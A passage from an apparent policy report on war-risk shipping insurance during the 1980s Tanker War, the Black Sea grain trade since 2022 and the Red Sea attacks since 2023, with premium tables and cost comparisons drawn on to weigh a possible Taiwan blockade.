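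The most widely published American count lists 451 attacks for 1981–87, 283 by Iraq and 168 by Iran. There were 16 in 1983, 71 in 1984, 47 in 1985, 111 in 1986 and 179 in 1987. Other counts differ a good deal. For 1984–87, the United Nations listed 340 ships, more than three quarters of them tankers, while the American count has 408 attacks.

Iraqi pilots usually fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a radar echo, often without seeing the ship. In May 1987 one pilot hit the American frigate Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. Iranian forces generally identified a ship before firing, but they had weaker weapons. Their aircraft used missiles designed to pierce tanks, and their speedboat crews fired rockets at the crew's quarters, so an Iranian attack could kill sailors but leave the ship able to sail. The United Nations recorded 116 dead and at least 37 missing in 1984–87. Time puts the number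 of civilian seamen killed at more than 400.

The Strauss Center, a research centre at the University of Texas, reports in *Strait of Hormuz – Tanker War* that 55 of the 239 oil tankers hit (23%) sank or became total losses, compared with 39% of bulk carriers and 34% of freighters. Its figures come from Martin Navias and E.R. Hooton's history *Tanker Wars* (1996). Supertankers are very large and carry their oil in many separate tanks, so a single missile often did damage that a shipyard could repair.

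The attacks also hit only a small share of the traffic. The U.S. Naval Institute estimated that 1–2% of the ships using the Gulf were attacked, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff report *War in the Persian Gulf* (1987) put the figure below 1% of transits through the Strait of Hormuz. If attackers hit 1% of voyages and destroyed 23% of the ships they hit, the average loss would be 0.23% of hull value per voyage, plus repairs. That is close to the 0.25–0.375% that insurers charged for a week on the Arab side of the Gulf. The estimate is crude, because attacks were much denser near Kharg, but it suggests why insurers could price the risk instead of refusing it.

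### Rates at Kharg and across the Gulf

Insurers raised rates within days when Iran joined the campaign in May 1984. After an attack on the Saudi tanker Yanbu Pride, hull rates for Kharg reached 7.5%, according to the Strauss Center's *Strait of Hormuz – Insurance Market*. *Gulf oil drought feared* (1984), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, put the cost of seven days' cover at about $300,000, on top of about $2 million to charter a tanker for a return trip to northern Europe.

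Tanker traffic collapsed briefly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf's tanker traffic slips as insurance rates go up* (1984) reported that tanker movements had fallen to one eighth of their usual volume, and the brokers and insurers it quoted blamed the premiums. But the London brokers in the Reuters report said that most owners were unwilling to risk their ships and crews, so fear probably caused much of the drop. The brokers also doubted that every owner would stay away, because about 400 tankers were idle for lack of business.

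By late July, after two weeks without a confirmed attack, Lloyd's underwriters had cut the seven-day rate for Kharg and nearby Bushire from 5% to 4%. The Press' *Insurance cut* (1984) reported that they had also returned the rate for Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the other Arab ports from 0.375% to 0.25%. Cover for Kharg cost 16 times as much as cover for Kuwait, about 200 kilometres away, because insurers were pricing each port by the attacks on the ships that used it. Kuwait thought even 0.375% was too much and cancelled its war cover at Lloyd's.

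The Kharg rate kept rising and falling with the attacks. Insurers halved their hull rates in January 1985 and doubled them in May, according to the Strauss Center. In December 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *'We're losing a ship a week' in Gulf war, says tanker broker* reported that cover for a six-month charter in Iranian waters cost 60% of the ship's value, or about 2.3% a week. An insurance broker named Baker told S&P Global in July 2026 that Lloyd's was so busy at the time that it opened on Saturday mornings. Baker added that ship tracking and instant news now let insurers change rates much faster.

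Insurers stayed in the market but faced large claims. By May 1984 they expected to pay a total of about $600 million, according to The Press' *81 ships caught in Gulf war* (1984). That included payments for about 80 ships trapped since 1980 in the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway between Iraq and Iran. The Strauss Center puts claims for the whole war at $2 billion, half of them against Lloyd's.

### Why the oil kept moving

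Iran cut the price of its oil to compensate buyers for the danger. As early as January 1981 it offered $7 off a $37 barrel at Kharg, while the extra insurance cost only 50 cents a barrel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran offers oil at bargain price*. The discount had to exceed the premium because buyers also wanted compensation for the delay, the trouble and the chance of losing a ship.

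The CIA's *Iraq-Iran* (1985) later found that the cost of moving and insuring oil from Kharg had risen from $1.29 to about $3 a barrel in about five weeks, and that Iran would probably have to discount its oil by more than that, $4–5 a barrel. On a supertanker carrying two million barrels, that discount is worth $8–10 million. In August 1984 Iran had refused further price concessions, and its oil sales and earnings fell by almost 40%. It resumed discounting, and by July 1987, the month the US Navy began escorting tankers to protect them from Iranian attack, its prices were low enough to draw a surge of American buyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bargain Prices Triggered Flood of Iran Oil Exports to U.S., Experts Say*.

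Oil producers on both sides of the Gulf also took on some of the risk that insurers normally covered. Iran sold its own hull cover, guaranteed by a London bank, at 15% of a ship's value when the commercial price was 60%. A London broker told The Christian Science Monitor that many tanker owners had accepted it. The Arab producers decided in June 1984 to compensate buyers for oil lost in attacks, according to The Press' *Oil buyers to be compensated* (1984). They hoped to hold down insurance rates without cutting their prices.

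Iran reduced the danger to foreign crews by splitting the voyage into two legs. Its own shuttle tankers (12 to 18 in September 1987) carried oil from Kharg to Sirri and Larak islands near the mouth of the Gulf, where foreign tankers loaded it farther from Iraq's airfields. Because of the glut, Iran could afford to replace lost tankers with large second-hand ones. But in September 1985 Iraqi raids slowed the shuttle and left only one of the 14 berths in Kharg's main terminal working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). A year later Iraqi aircraft reached Larak by refuelling in flight.

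These attacks hurt Iran. The Senate staff estimated that its exports fell from 1.5–1.8 million barrels a day to about 700,000 in late 1986, then recovered to perhaps 2.5 million when Iraq paused its attacks in the summer of 1987. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *No Higher Honor* goes too far in claiming that all the attacks really did was raise insurance rates. Iran's losses hardly affected importers because other producers had spare capacity. New pipelines also carried a growing share of Gulf oil overland, and the price of oil halved over the first seven years of the war.

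### The American escorts

In late 1986 Kuwait, whose ships were increasingly under attack, asked foreign governments for protection. The Reagan administration agreed to put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag, partly to limit the Soviet role in the Gulf. To comply with American law, Kuwait set up a company in Delaware to own the ships, as FDD's *Maritime Protection of Taiwan's Energy Vulnerability* (2025) explains. The Coast Guard inspected the tankers, and the Pentagon obtained a waiver that let them sail with mostly foreign crews under American masters.

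The escorts, Operation Earnest Will, began on 21–22 July 1987. On 24 July one of the first two tankers, the Bridgeton, struck a mine. In October an Iranian Silkworm missile hit another reflagged ship, the Sea Isle City, near Kuwait's main oil port. Over 14 months the navy escorted 259 ships in 127 convoys, according to USIP's *U.S.-Iran Showdown in the Gulf*, but thousands of ships passed through the strait every year. The reflagged tankers carried mostly refined products and liquefied gas, so Kuwait still needed unescorted foreign ships to carry most of its crude.

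The rates that newspapers and the oil newsletter MEES reported at the time give little support to the claim that the escort operation cut war premiums sharply. Writers on Taiwan now cite the operation as evidence that a government can calm an insurance market. Tang, in *The Insurance Trigger* (2026), writes that "by some accounts" premiums fell by more than half, and credits Washington's willingness to stand behind the commercial risk. MEES's *Lloyd's Doubles Insurance for Ships Sailing to Kuwait* (1987) gives a rate from before the escorts, and the Los Angeles Times' *Lloyd's Imposes 50% Boost in Insurance Premiums* gives the first large change after they began. The table adds the later changes.

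| Date | Cover | Change in rate | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1987 | Hulls, Kuwait | Doubled to 0.375% | Iranian attacks on Kuwait's traffic | MEES |
| June 1987 | Ships bound for Kuwait | Up 33% | Fourth ship to strike a mine off Kuwait | MEES |
| September 1987 | Ships in the Gulf | Up 50% | Attacks resumed after a lull; escorts six weeks old | Los Angeles Times |
| October 1987 | Cargo, Kuwait and northern Saudi Arabia | 0.50% to 0.75% | Missile attack on Kuwait's offshore terminal | Los Angeles Times |
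| May 1988 | Non-oil cargo, south-western Gulf | 0.30% to 0.25% | US protection extended to neutral ships in late April | Los Angeles Times |
| August 1988 | Oil cargo, northern and southern Gulf | 0.375% to 0.25% | Date set for a ceasefire | Los Angeles Times |

Premiums rose during the first three months of the escorts and fell in 1988. After the ceasefire announcement, the oil cargo rate was two thirds below Kuwait's peak rate of October 1987. But that peak came while the navy was already escorting tankers, and the last cut followed the ceasefire. Just before that cut, in August, the rate was a quarter below the 0.50% that applied to Kuwait's cargo before the October increase. The escorts may have contributed to this fall, since the cut of May 1988 came less than three weeks after the United States extended its protection to all neutral shipping. The Strauss Center judges that the escorts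 were slow to affect rates.

Attacks on ships trading with Kuwait rose from 10 in 1986 to 40 in 1987, and 16 of the 40 came after the US escorts began. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, found that attacks across the Gulf peaked in 1987 and the first half of 1988, when the US Navy was strongest there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *But Critics Cite Rise in Violence*. FDD's claim that losses were far lower after the reflagging may hold for the reflagged tankers, but Iran kept attacking other neutral ships, and insurers had to price the risk to those ships too. The escorts also cost at least $17 million a month above normal spending and drew the United States into several battles with Iran. In July 1988 an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a warplane and shot it down, killing 290 people.

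*Better Lucky Than Good* (Kelley, 2007), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that the operation depended on Iran choosing to stop its attacks, and that American planners never properly examined why Iran might continue them. S&P Global's *Marine insurers seek solutions as Gulf shipping threats evolve* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the shipping industry doubted that convoys would deter Iranian missiles and drones at all.

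### Tankers then, chips now

At 1984 rates, war-risk premiums would burden Taiwan's gas imports far more than its container trade. A premium of 7.5% of hull value on a $100 million container ship would come to only $1,500 for each of 5,000 containers. On a $250 million LNG tanker, it would come to almost $19 million, a third of the value of the cargo. As the buyer, Taiwan would have to absorb that premium and probably pay shipowners extra for the danger, as Iran did through its discounts.

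Iran had to discount its oil because its customers could buy elsewhere. Buyers of AI accelerators have no such alternative, so they would pay almost any insurance premium on chips that could still leave Taiwan. If chips could not leave, no other producer would have the spare capacity to replace them. In 1985 the CIA thought the oil market could easily replace all the exports of Iran, Iraq and Kuwait, but that losing every Gulf terminal would remove more than twice as much oil as producers elsewhere could add. For leading-edge chips, losing Taiwan would be closer to losing the whole Gulf.

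The attackers of the 1980s were also weak. In 1984 Iraq was attacking tankers with five Super Étendard aircraft, and the CIA estimated its stock of Exocets at 100–125. According to FDD, China has almost 400 navy ships, about 225 large coast guard vessels and more than 1,000 militia boats. FDD still recommends preparing escorts for ships bound for Taiwan. Iran could move its loading points away from Iraq's airfields, but all of Taiwan's LNG terminals are on the coast that faces China. Iran never tried to close the Strait of Hormuz, because its own oil had to pass through it, whereas China could stop ships bound for Taiwan without stopping those bound for its own ports.

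## Ukrainian grain shipping in the Black Sea since 2022

Russia closed Ukraine's main ports when it invaded in February 2022, something Iran had never tried to do to a neighbour in the Gulf. Ukraine regained its sea route in August 2022 through an agreement that Russia signed. Russia withdrew from the agreement a year later, and Ukraine reopened the route without Russian consent. In July 2026 Russian missiles and drones emptied the ports of ships again, although insurers were still selling cover.

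### The port closures and the trapped ships

The Joint War Committee listed the Ukrainian and Russian waters of the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov on 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion. In early March it extended the listing to roughly the northern half of the Black Sea and many inland waterways, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's Joint War Committee lists northern half of Black Sea* (2022). By then the committee knew of three ship losses, all near Odesa.

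Ukraine closed its ports on the day of the invasion and mined the approaches to Odesa, while Russian warships controlled the open sea. Before the war the country had shipped up to 6 million tonnes of grain a month, along with metals, chemicals and much of the neon that chipmakers used in their lasers. By April, underwriters were quoting as much as 10% of hull value for Black Sea voyages, and some named prices they knew owners would refuse, according to Fortune (2022). Those quotes mattered mainly for Russian cargo, because ships could not reach Odesa at any premium.

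The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, counted about 94 ships and 2,000 seafarers stuck in Ukrainian ports at the start of the war. The grain agreement later allowed ships carrying food to leave, but not those with other cargo. The container ship Joseph Schulte stayed in Odesa for almost 18 months. A war policy with a twelve-month waiting period would have treated it as a total loss in February 2023, six months before it sailed out undamaged. Some Ukrainian claims have gone to court. A Greek owner is suing Berkshire Hathaway and several Lloyd's syndicates, according to Insurance Day's *Black Sea shipping attacks see hull war premiums surge*.

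### The grain agreement and its inspections

The Black Sea Grain Initiative, signed in Istanbul on 22 July 2022, reopened Odesa, Chornomorsk and Pivdennyi to ships carrying food and fertiliser. Ukraine and Russia signed separate copies with Turkey and the United Nations, and each promised not to attack the ships or the port facilities that served them. Russia hit the port of Odesa with missiles the next day, but the first ship still left on 1 August.

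Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN staff ran the system from a joint centre in Istanbul. An owner registered a voyage with the centre, and a mixed team boarded the empty ship near the Bosphorus to check that it carried no weapons. Ukrainian pilots then guided it through the mines. After loading, the ship returned to Turkish waters for a second inspection. Over the year, ships carried almost 33 million tonnes under the agreement, with a monthly peak of 4.2 million in October 2022.

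In July 2022 the broker Marsh and the Lloyd's insurer Ascot launched As One, a facility that offered up to $50 million of cargo and war cover per voyage for food shipped under the Black Sea Grain Initiative. Shipowners still had to insure their hulls separately. When Russia suspended its participation in the initiative on 29 October, Ascot stopped writing cover for new shipments until Russia returned four days later. Ships already in the corridor kept sailing, with Turkey and the UN managing the traffic.

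The inspections let Russia slow the trade without attacking ships. Teams completed more than ten a day in October 2022 but only about three a day in May 2023, when Russia was also refusing to register ships bound for Pivdennyi. Exports fell to 1.3 million tonnes that month. Ukraine accused the Russian inspectors of stalling, while Russia complained that Western restrictions on banking and insurance still held back its own exports.

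### The reinsurers leave

Most reinsurance contracts renew on 1 January. At the start of 2023, with large claims pending for the aircraft stranded in Russia, many reinsurers excluded war losses in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus from the new contracts. Several protection and indemnity clubs passed the exclusion on to customers outside their mutual cover.

The exclusion also affected Japan. Three large Japanese insurers told customers that they would stop war cover for ships in Russian waters because they could no longer reinsure the risk, although no one had attacked an LNG tanker near Sakhalin. The withdrawal threatened Japan's imports of LNG from Sakhalin. The Japanese government pressed the insurers to reconsider, and within about a week they had found enough reinsurance to continue, on more expensive terms.

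Grain exports from Odesa barely changed, staying around 3 million tonnes a month through the first quarter of 2023, because London insurers kept more of the risk themselves or bought separate cover for it. In February, the Ukrainian parliament approved a $500 million fund to compensate owners for damage to ships entering its ports, according to Reuters.

### Ukraine's own corridor

Russia left the agreement on 17 July 2023. Two days later it announced that it would treat any ship bound for Ukraine as a possible carrier of military cargo, and it bombed the ports of Odesa and the Danube. According to GTR's *Cheaper insurance pledged for Ukraine grain shipments*, the steep insurance premiums that followed held back exports.

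In August 2023 the Ukrainian navy declared a corridor of its own. Ships followed the coast from Odesa to the Romanian border, then continued through the territorial waters of Romania and Bulgaria, both NATO members. The Joseph Schulte was the first ship to use it, on 16 August, and the first inbound cargo ships arrived a month later. To stop this traffic, Russian warships would have had to come within range of Ukraine's coastal missiles. Ukrainian sea drones had crippled a Russian landing ship near Novorossiysk on 4 August, and in September missiles wrecked a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol. By October Russia had moved much of its Black Sea Fleet east.

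Private insurers returned before any subsidy was in place. In September the London broker Miller set up a hull and cargo facility for grain from the three ports but did not name its underwriters, according to Insurance Journal (2023). On the day Ukraine announced cheaper cover, Polityuk (2023) reported in *Ukraine and Britain Reach Deal on Discounted Insurance for Black Sea Exports* that the corridor had carried almost 4 million tonnes by 14 November.

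### How the Unity facility shares a loss

Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, arranged that cheaper cover, called Unity, with the Ukrainian government. Lloyd's insurers led by Ascot offered up to $50 million of hull war cover per ship and a separate $50 million for liabilities. Two state-owned Ukrainian banks, Ukreximbank and Ukrgasbank, issued standby letters of credit, which are promises to pay on demand. Germany's DZ Bank confirmed them, so a London insurer could collect in Frankfurt even if the Ukrainian banks failed to pay.

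The letters of credit form what the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) calls a "first loss" fund. Ukrainian money covers the earliest claims, and insurers pay from their own capital only when it runs out. Suppose the fund held $20 million and insurers covered 100 voyages by ships worth $30 million each. If one ship sank, insurers without the fund would need to charge at least 1% of hull value to cover the $30 million claim. With the fund, they would bear only $10 million and could charge about 0.33%. A second sinking would cost them the full $30 million because the fund would be empty.

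The subsidy therefore works best when insurers expect few losses. It lowers the price of insuring a risk they are already willing to take, but offers little protection against a long campaign. The limit of $50 million per ship is enough for a grain carrier but not for a large container ship or an LNG tanker. S&P Global described Unity as one of several small-scale efforts that might offer lessons for larger ones.

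In March 2024 the partners extended Unity from food to all non-military cargo, including iron ore, steel and electrical equipment (Insurance Journal, 2024). The ports of the Odesa area handled more than 146.5 million tonnes from August 2023 to October 2025, according to a headline in *Страхування рейсу до чорноморських портів подорожчало до $2,5 млн* (2026), from the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews. That is about 5.6 million tonnes a month, roughly twice the average under the grain agreement, but the newer figure includes cargo that the agreement did not allow.

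### Attacks and premiums in 2025 and 2026

By November 2025, war-risk cover for Ukrainian ports cost about 0.4% of hull value. Ukrainian naval drones then hit two tankers heading for a Russian port, and insurers raised rates for both countries, as Reuters' *Black Sea War Risk Insurance Jumps After Drone Strikes on Sanctioned Tankers* reported. Insurance Journal's *Black Sea War Risk Insurance Soars 250% After Ship Attacks* (2025) found quotes twice as high two days later, and Claims Journal's *Surging Oil Tanker Insurance Points to Growing Black Sea Chaos* (2026) described another rise in January. Single quotes are only a rough guide, since before the November attacks Marsh put the rate for Russian ports at 0.25–0.3%, while Reuters' sources put it at around 0.6%.

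The higher price of cover did not stop the trade. Ukraine's seaports handled 82 million tonnes in 2025, or 6.8 million a month, and 42.4 million in the first half of 2026, or 7.1 million a month, according to BlackSeaNews. Cover cost more than twice as much in that half-year as it had in November.

Russian strikes drove most ships away from Ukraine's Black Sea ports in July 2026. Russia struck 28 civilian vessels and killed 21 people between 20 June and 20 July, according to prosecutors quoted in Reuters' *Shipowners Halt Calls at Ukraine's Black Sea Ports, Wary of Russian Strikes* (2026). One missile killed ten people on a ship carrying corn. On 22 July no ship entered the ports, although the agriculture minister, Taras Vysotskyi, said the state had imposed no restrictions. The container lines Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd suspended operations at Chornomorsk, Radio Svoboda's *ЗМІ* reported. By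 late August, weekly exports of grain and oilseeds were more than 90% below their early-July level, according to Thomas (2026), in *Russian strikes on Odesa ports push Ukrainian farms toward bankruptcy, Bloomberg reports*. Skubii (2026), in *Russia Is Cutting Off Ukraine’s Grain Exports Again*, calls this a blockade, though Russia enforced it mostly with missiles and drones.

Ukraine recorded 57 attacks on ships in July 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Black Sea Attacks Strain Global Commodity Flows* (2026). If an average ship loads about 27,000 tonnes, the ports received about 3,000 ships in 2025, and attackers hit about 0.5% of them. At the traffic levels of early 2026, 57 attacks in a month would mean that attackers hit more than 20% of ships. By early August, insurers were charging up to 2% of a ship's value. That would cover the losses only if the average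 attack cost less than a tenth of the ship's value, without counting any compensation for the crew.

| Date | Additional premium, share of hull value | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Up to 10% | Black Sea ports | Fortune |
| Late November 2025 | 0.4% | Ukrainian ports | Reuters |
| 1 December 2025 | 0.5% | Ukrainian ports | Reuters |
| 3 December 2025 | Up to 1% | Some Ukrainian ports | Insurance Journal |
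| End of December 2025 | About 0.7% | Any port in the region | Claims Journal |
| Mid-January 2026 | About 1% | Any port in the region | Claims Journal |
| Early August 2026 | Up to 2% | Black Sea terminals | MarineLink |
| October 2026 | About $2.5 million a voyage, or 8% for a $30 million ship | Ukrainian and Russian ports | BlackSeaNews |

The October figure comes from a Ukrainian grain exchange, which put the usual cost before the blockade at $150,000–250,000. The October cost equals $35.70 per tonne of grain, about a fifth of the price of milling wheat at the Danube ports. Quotes for river ports reached double-digit percentages, according to Insurance Day's *Black Sea war risk rates ‘all over the place’*.

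Russia then extended the attacks to ships waiting to enter the Danube. In three weeks of October, attackers hit at least eight cargo ships off Romania and Bulgaria and left about 34 sailors dead or missing, according to MarineLink's *Black Sea Shipping Faces Insurance Squeeze as Constanta Port Stays Resilient* (2026). A London insurance source said owners could still get cover for Romanian waters, though a few insurers were avoiding them.

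Ukraine's government responded with further funding in October, approving payments of up to 80% of war losses that insurers do not cover, including lost cargo and harm to crews (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Approves Up to 80% Cover for Eligible Vessel-Related War Losses*, 2026). Owners must hold valid insurance and apply within 180 days (UNN, *Держава компенсуватиме до 80% воєнних збитків цивільному судноплавству*, 2026). A month later the ports were still blocked. Vysotskyi expected grain exports of 24.6 million tonnes for the season if the blockage continued, down from 38 million (Good, *Black Sea Port Blockages Threaten Ukraine's Next Grain Crop*, 2026). On 3 December Russia said it had struck two more cargo ships near Odesa.

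### What reopened the route

The agreement was the main reason for the first reopening. Ukraine sank the Russian flagship Moskva in April 2022, and Russia abandoned Snake Island, which overlooks the route to Odesa, on 30 June. Small ships soon returned to the Danube ports, but the large ports stayed shut until Russia signed the agreement. The cargo facility also depended on the agreement, as Ascot's pause in October 2022 showed. Ships kept coming after reinsurers left while the agreement remained in force, but exports fell by more than half when inspections slowed, even though the insurance had not changed.

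In the autumn of 2023 Ukraine had neither the agreement nor subsidised insurance, yet almost 4 million tonnes moved in three months. The best explanation is the retreat of Russia's fleet, though the shelter of NATO members' waters and the private cover that brokers arranged also helped. This flow was about half the average under the agreement, and it grew several times over after Unity began. Unity probably sped up that growth, but shipowners also had a growing record of safe voyages to rely on, and the corridor was open to metals and ore as well as grain, so the volumes alone can't show how much the cheaper cover added.

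Insurance is a less convincing explanation for the summer of 2026, when cover was available but shipowners stopped coming because crews were dying. Russia's fleet had not retaken the western Black Sea either. Pushing it back had protected shipping only while Russia lacked the means or the will to attack merchant ships from a distance.

Russia may have held back partly to protect its own trade. Ukraine greatly expanded its attacks on Russian shipping in the summer of 2026, and its drone commander claimed that Ukraine had struck 116 vessels in the Sea of Azov by mid-July, according to Insurance Journal's *Russian Strike on Ukraine's Odesa Kills Three* (2026). *Black Sea grain war escalates* (Axe, 2026) reported that by October Russia's wheat exports had fallen by 75% and Ukraine's by nearly half, but Putin rejected a pause in the strikes. Despite the damage to both sides, they had not reached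 a second agreement by early December.

### Would Taiwan get a grain agreement?

Ukraine could withstand port closures for longer than Taiwan could. Vysotskyi said in July that a month without ships would not affect the year's exports. Farmers can store grain, and stocks could reach about 30 million tonnes by the end of 2027. Ukraine also has railways into the European Union and ports on the Danube, which together could carry about half of what the Black Sea ports had handled. Taiwan has no land border, and its gas stocks would run down within days.

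Bulk carriers and LNG tankers also differ in their exposure in port. A bulk carrier may take several days to load, and 35 of the 57 attacks in July 2026 hit ships in port. An LNG tanker can unload in about a day, but only at one of a few terminals whose exact locations China knows.

An inspection system would be harder to arrange for Taiwan, because China claims the island as its territory and would be asserting that claim by inspecting ships in a quarantine. In Ukraine's case, Russia wanted to stop weapons getting in and did not claim the right to run customs at Odesa. Parallel documents like those signed in Istanbul could spare Beijing and Taipei from recognising each other, but the UN, which does not recognise Taiwan as a state, would be an awkward signatory. No third country controls the approaches to Taiwan as Turkey controls the Bosphorus. The centre in Istanbul also struggled to inspect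 more than about ten ships a day, while Taiwan's ports receive roughly a hundred. China could also slow the inspections whenever it wanted a concession.

A narrow agreement to let food and medicine into Taiwan is plausible, because China would gain little from starving people it calls its own citizens. An agreement would be less likely to cover fuel, since cutting off fuel would be among China's strongest forms of pressure, and less likely still to cover advanced chips. The Istanbul agreement never covered industrial goods and applied only to ships, while Ukraine's airspace stayed closed to civil flights. A similar agreement over Taiwan could therefore let grain in by sea while accelerators still could not be flown out.

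## Attacks in the Red Sea and the diversion around Africa since 2023

The Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. Within weeks most container lines were sailing around Africa instead of using the Suez Canal. A ship from Shanghai could reach Rotterdam around the Cape of Good Hope, whereas ships bound for Odesa or Kharg Island had no route that avoided the danger. The diversion lasted more than two and a half years, although war cover for the Red Sea was available for nearly all of that time.

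### Two campaigns

On 19 November 2023 Houthi fighters landed by helicopter on the car carrier Galaxy Leader and took it to Yemen, where they held its 25 crew for 14 months. They said they were targeting Israeli ships because of the war in Gaza. They soon added ships bound for Israel, then American and British ships, and also hit ships with no obvious link to any of these countries. Every ship sailing between the Suez Canal and the Indian Ocean has to pass Yemen through the Bab el-Mandeb, a strait about 30 kilometres wide.

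On 15 December 2023 the Houthis hit two container ships near the Bab el-Mandeb strait. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd suspended their Red Sea sailings that day, and MSC and CMA CGM followed a day later. By the end of 2024 the Houthis had attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sunk two and killed four seafarers. After a lull of several months they sank two more, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, in one week of July 2025. At least nine seafarers had died by the time the attacks stopped with the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025.

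The second campaign has narrower aims. On 20 July 2026 the Houthis declared a naval blockade of Saudi Arabia, and two nights later they struck a Saudi tanker off Jizan, according to MarineLink's *Shipping Insurance Costs for Red Sea Voyages Surge After Houthi Attacks* (2026). On 11 August the Tihamah, a small Egyptian-owned cargo ship, was attacked. MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) reported four deaths, citing Yemen's transport ministry, while Associated Press' *Iranian-backed Houthis kill six in attack on vessel in Bab el-Mandeb* (2026) reported six. The Houthis did not claim that attack. In September they captured the port of Mocha and the island of Perim in the middle of the Bab el-Mandeb strait, but they still promised to attack only ships linked to Saudi Arabia.

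### Traffic through the canal

About 26,000 ships used the Suez Canal in 2023, according to *Navigating troubled waters* (2024), a report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The canal authority counted about 13,200 in 2024. Container traffic fell much further than the total. The figures below come from BIMCO's analysis of Clarksons data, in MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026), and are in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), the space one 20-foot container takes up.

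| Period | Container ship capacity through the canal per week |
|---|---|
| 2023, average until late December | 1,290,000 TEU |
| Last week of 2023 | 330,000 TEU |
| February 2024 to mid-2026, average | 141,000 TEU |
| First two weeks of October 2026 | 753,000 TEU |

According to UNCTAD's distances, the detour adds about 41% to the voyage from Singapore to Rotterdam and 74% to a tanker's voyage from the Saudi port of Ras Tanura. The Singapore voyage becomes roughly 3,500 nautical miles longer, which takes about nine days at 16 knots. Carriers usually allow an extra ten days to two weeks.

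Container lines began returning to the Red Sea in July 2026, two weeks before the Houthis declared their blockade, and continued to return afterwards. BIMCO counted changes to 16 services by mid-October. According to Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal*, CMA CGM had sailed through the Red Sea throughout, and Evergreen and ZIM were the only two of the ten largest lines that had not begun to return. Schuler (2026), in *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Expand Suez Canal Return With Three More Gemini Services*, reported that three more main Asia–Europe services would switch back to the Suez Canal between 4 December and mid-January.

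Ship & Bunker's 63% refers to ships assigned to Far East–Europe services that use the Red Sea. BIMCO compared capacity through the Suez Canal with capacity around the Cape of Good Hope on all trades, and found 36% going through the canal, down from 80% before the attacks. The two figures are compatible because a service can count as restored while many of its ships are still finishing the longer route, and because BIMCO's figure also includes ships that do not sail between the Far East and Europe.

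### The cost of each route

The Joint War Committee expanded its listed area on 18 December 2023, and insurers raised their rates the same month. The table gives the additional premium for a voyage through the southern Red Sea. UNCTAD cited a rate above 0.3% for the last weeks of 2023, though some quotes were about twice as high. The figures for 2026 come from MarineLink's July report and its *Oil Tanker Insurance Triples Amidst Global Shipping Tensions* (2026). The rest are brokers' quotes from press reports at the time.

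| Date | Share of hull value | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2023 | Under 0.1% | Before the main lines left |
| Late December 2023 | 0.3–0.7% | Attacks on container ships |
| January 2024 | 0.7–1% | US and British air strikes on Yemen begin |
| September 2024 | Up to 2% | After the attack on the loaded tanker Sounion; some underwriters paused cover |
| July 2025 | 0.7–1%, from 0.3% the week before | Two ships sunk |
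| Mid-July 2026 | 0.3% | Before the blockade of Saudi Arabia |
| 23 July 2026 | Over 1% | Attack off Jizan |
| 24 September 2026 | 0.2–0.3% | Tankers with no Saudi connection |
| 24 September 2026 | About 3% | Saudi-linked tankers calling at Yanbu |
| 24 September 2026 | Up to 7% | Ports south of Yanbu |

An example shows why many owners diverted even though they could still buy cover. A hypothetical container ship worth $150 million sails from Singapore to Rotterdam. It burns 110 tonnes of fuel a day, costs $60,000 a day to hire and would pay a canal toll of $600,000. Going around Africa adds nine days and 990 tonnes of fuel, which cost about $600 a tonne in January 2024 and $930 in Singapore in October 2026.

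| Cost for one voyage | January 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fuel around Africa | $0.59m | $0.92m |
| Nine more days of ship time | $0.54m | $0.54m |
| Canal toll saved | –$0.60m | –$0.60m |
| Net extra cost of the Cape route | $0.53m | $0.86m |
| War premium through the Red Sea | $1.05m (0.7%) | $0.38m (0.25%) |
| Cheaper route | Cape, by $0.52m | Canal, by $0.48m |

In January 2024, sailing around the Cape of Good Hope became cheaper than using the Red Sea once the war-risk premium exceeded about 0.36% of hull value. By October 2026, higher fuel prices had raised that threshold to about 0.57%, while the premium for most ships had fallen well below it. Both thresholds assume the same rounded figures for ship hire and the canal toll, but the comparison fits what container lines did.

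The example leaves out the danger to the crew, which adds little to the wage bill. Even at double pay, a crew of 25 earns only a few thousand dollars extra for the days in the danger zone. But there were about 100 attacks in the 13 months when some 14,000 ships used the canal, so a line sending 500 ships a year could expect three or four. The risk to a Western line was probably higher, because many of the ships that kept sailing had Chinese or Russian connections and were less likely to be targeted. A line also had to consider whether its crews would agree to go and how customers would react if one of its ships was set on fire.

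Cost cannot explain some tanker owners' choices in 2026. A 3% premium at Yanbu comes to about $3 million, and hiring a tanker cost at least $500,000 a day. Oil for Asia that avoids the Bab el-Mandeb has to go north through the Suez Canal and around Africa, which takes about four weeks longer. The extra hire alone would cost $14 million, so an owner who takes that route is paying several times the premium to avoid the danger. Pankaj Khanna, chief executive of the tanker company Heidmar, told Reuters that the company was avoiding Saudi ports altogether but still sailing through the Red Sea.

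Insurers and shipowners both treated ships with a Saudi connection as a greater risk. Cover for such a ship cost more than ten times as much as cover for one without, in the same waters and the same week. This difference helps to explain why container lines kept returning to the Red Sea as the Houthis advanced along the coast. gCaptain noted in *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (2026) that the declared targets were Saudi, and that Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd had reserved the right to turn back if the fighting escalated.

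### Longer voyages and scarce ships

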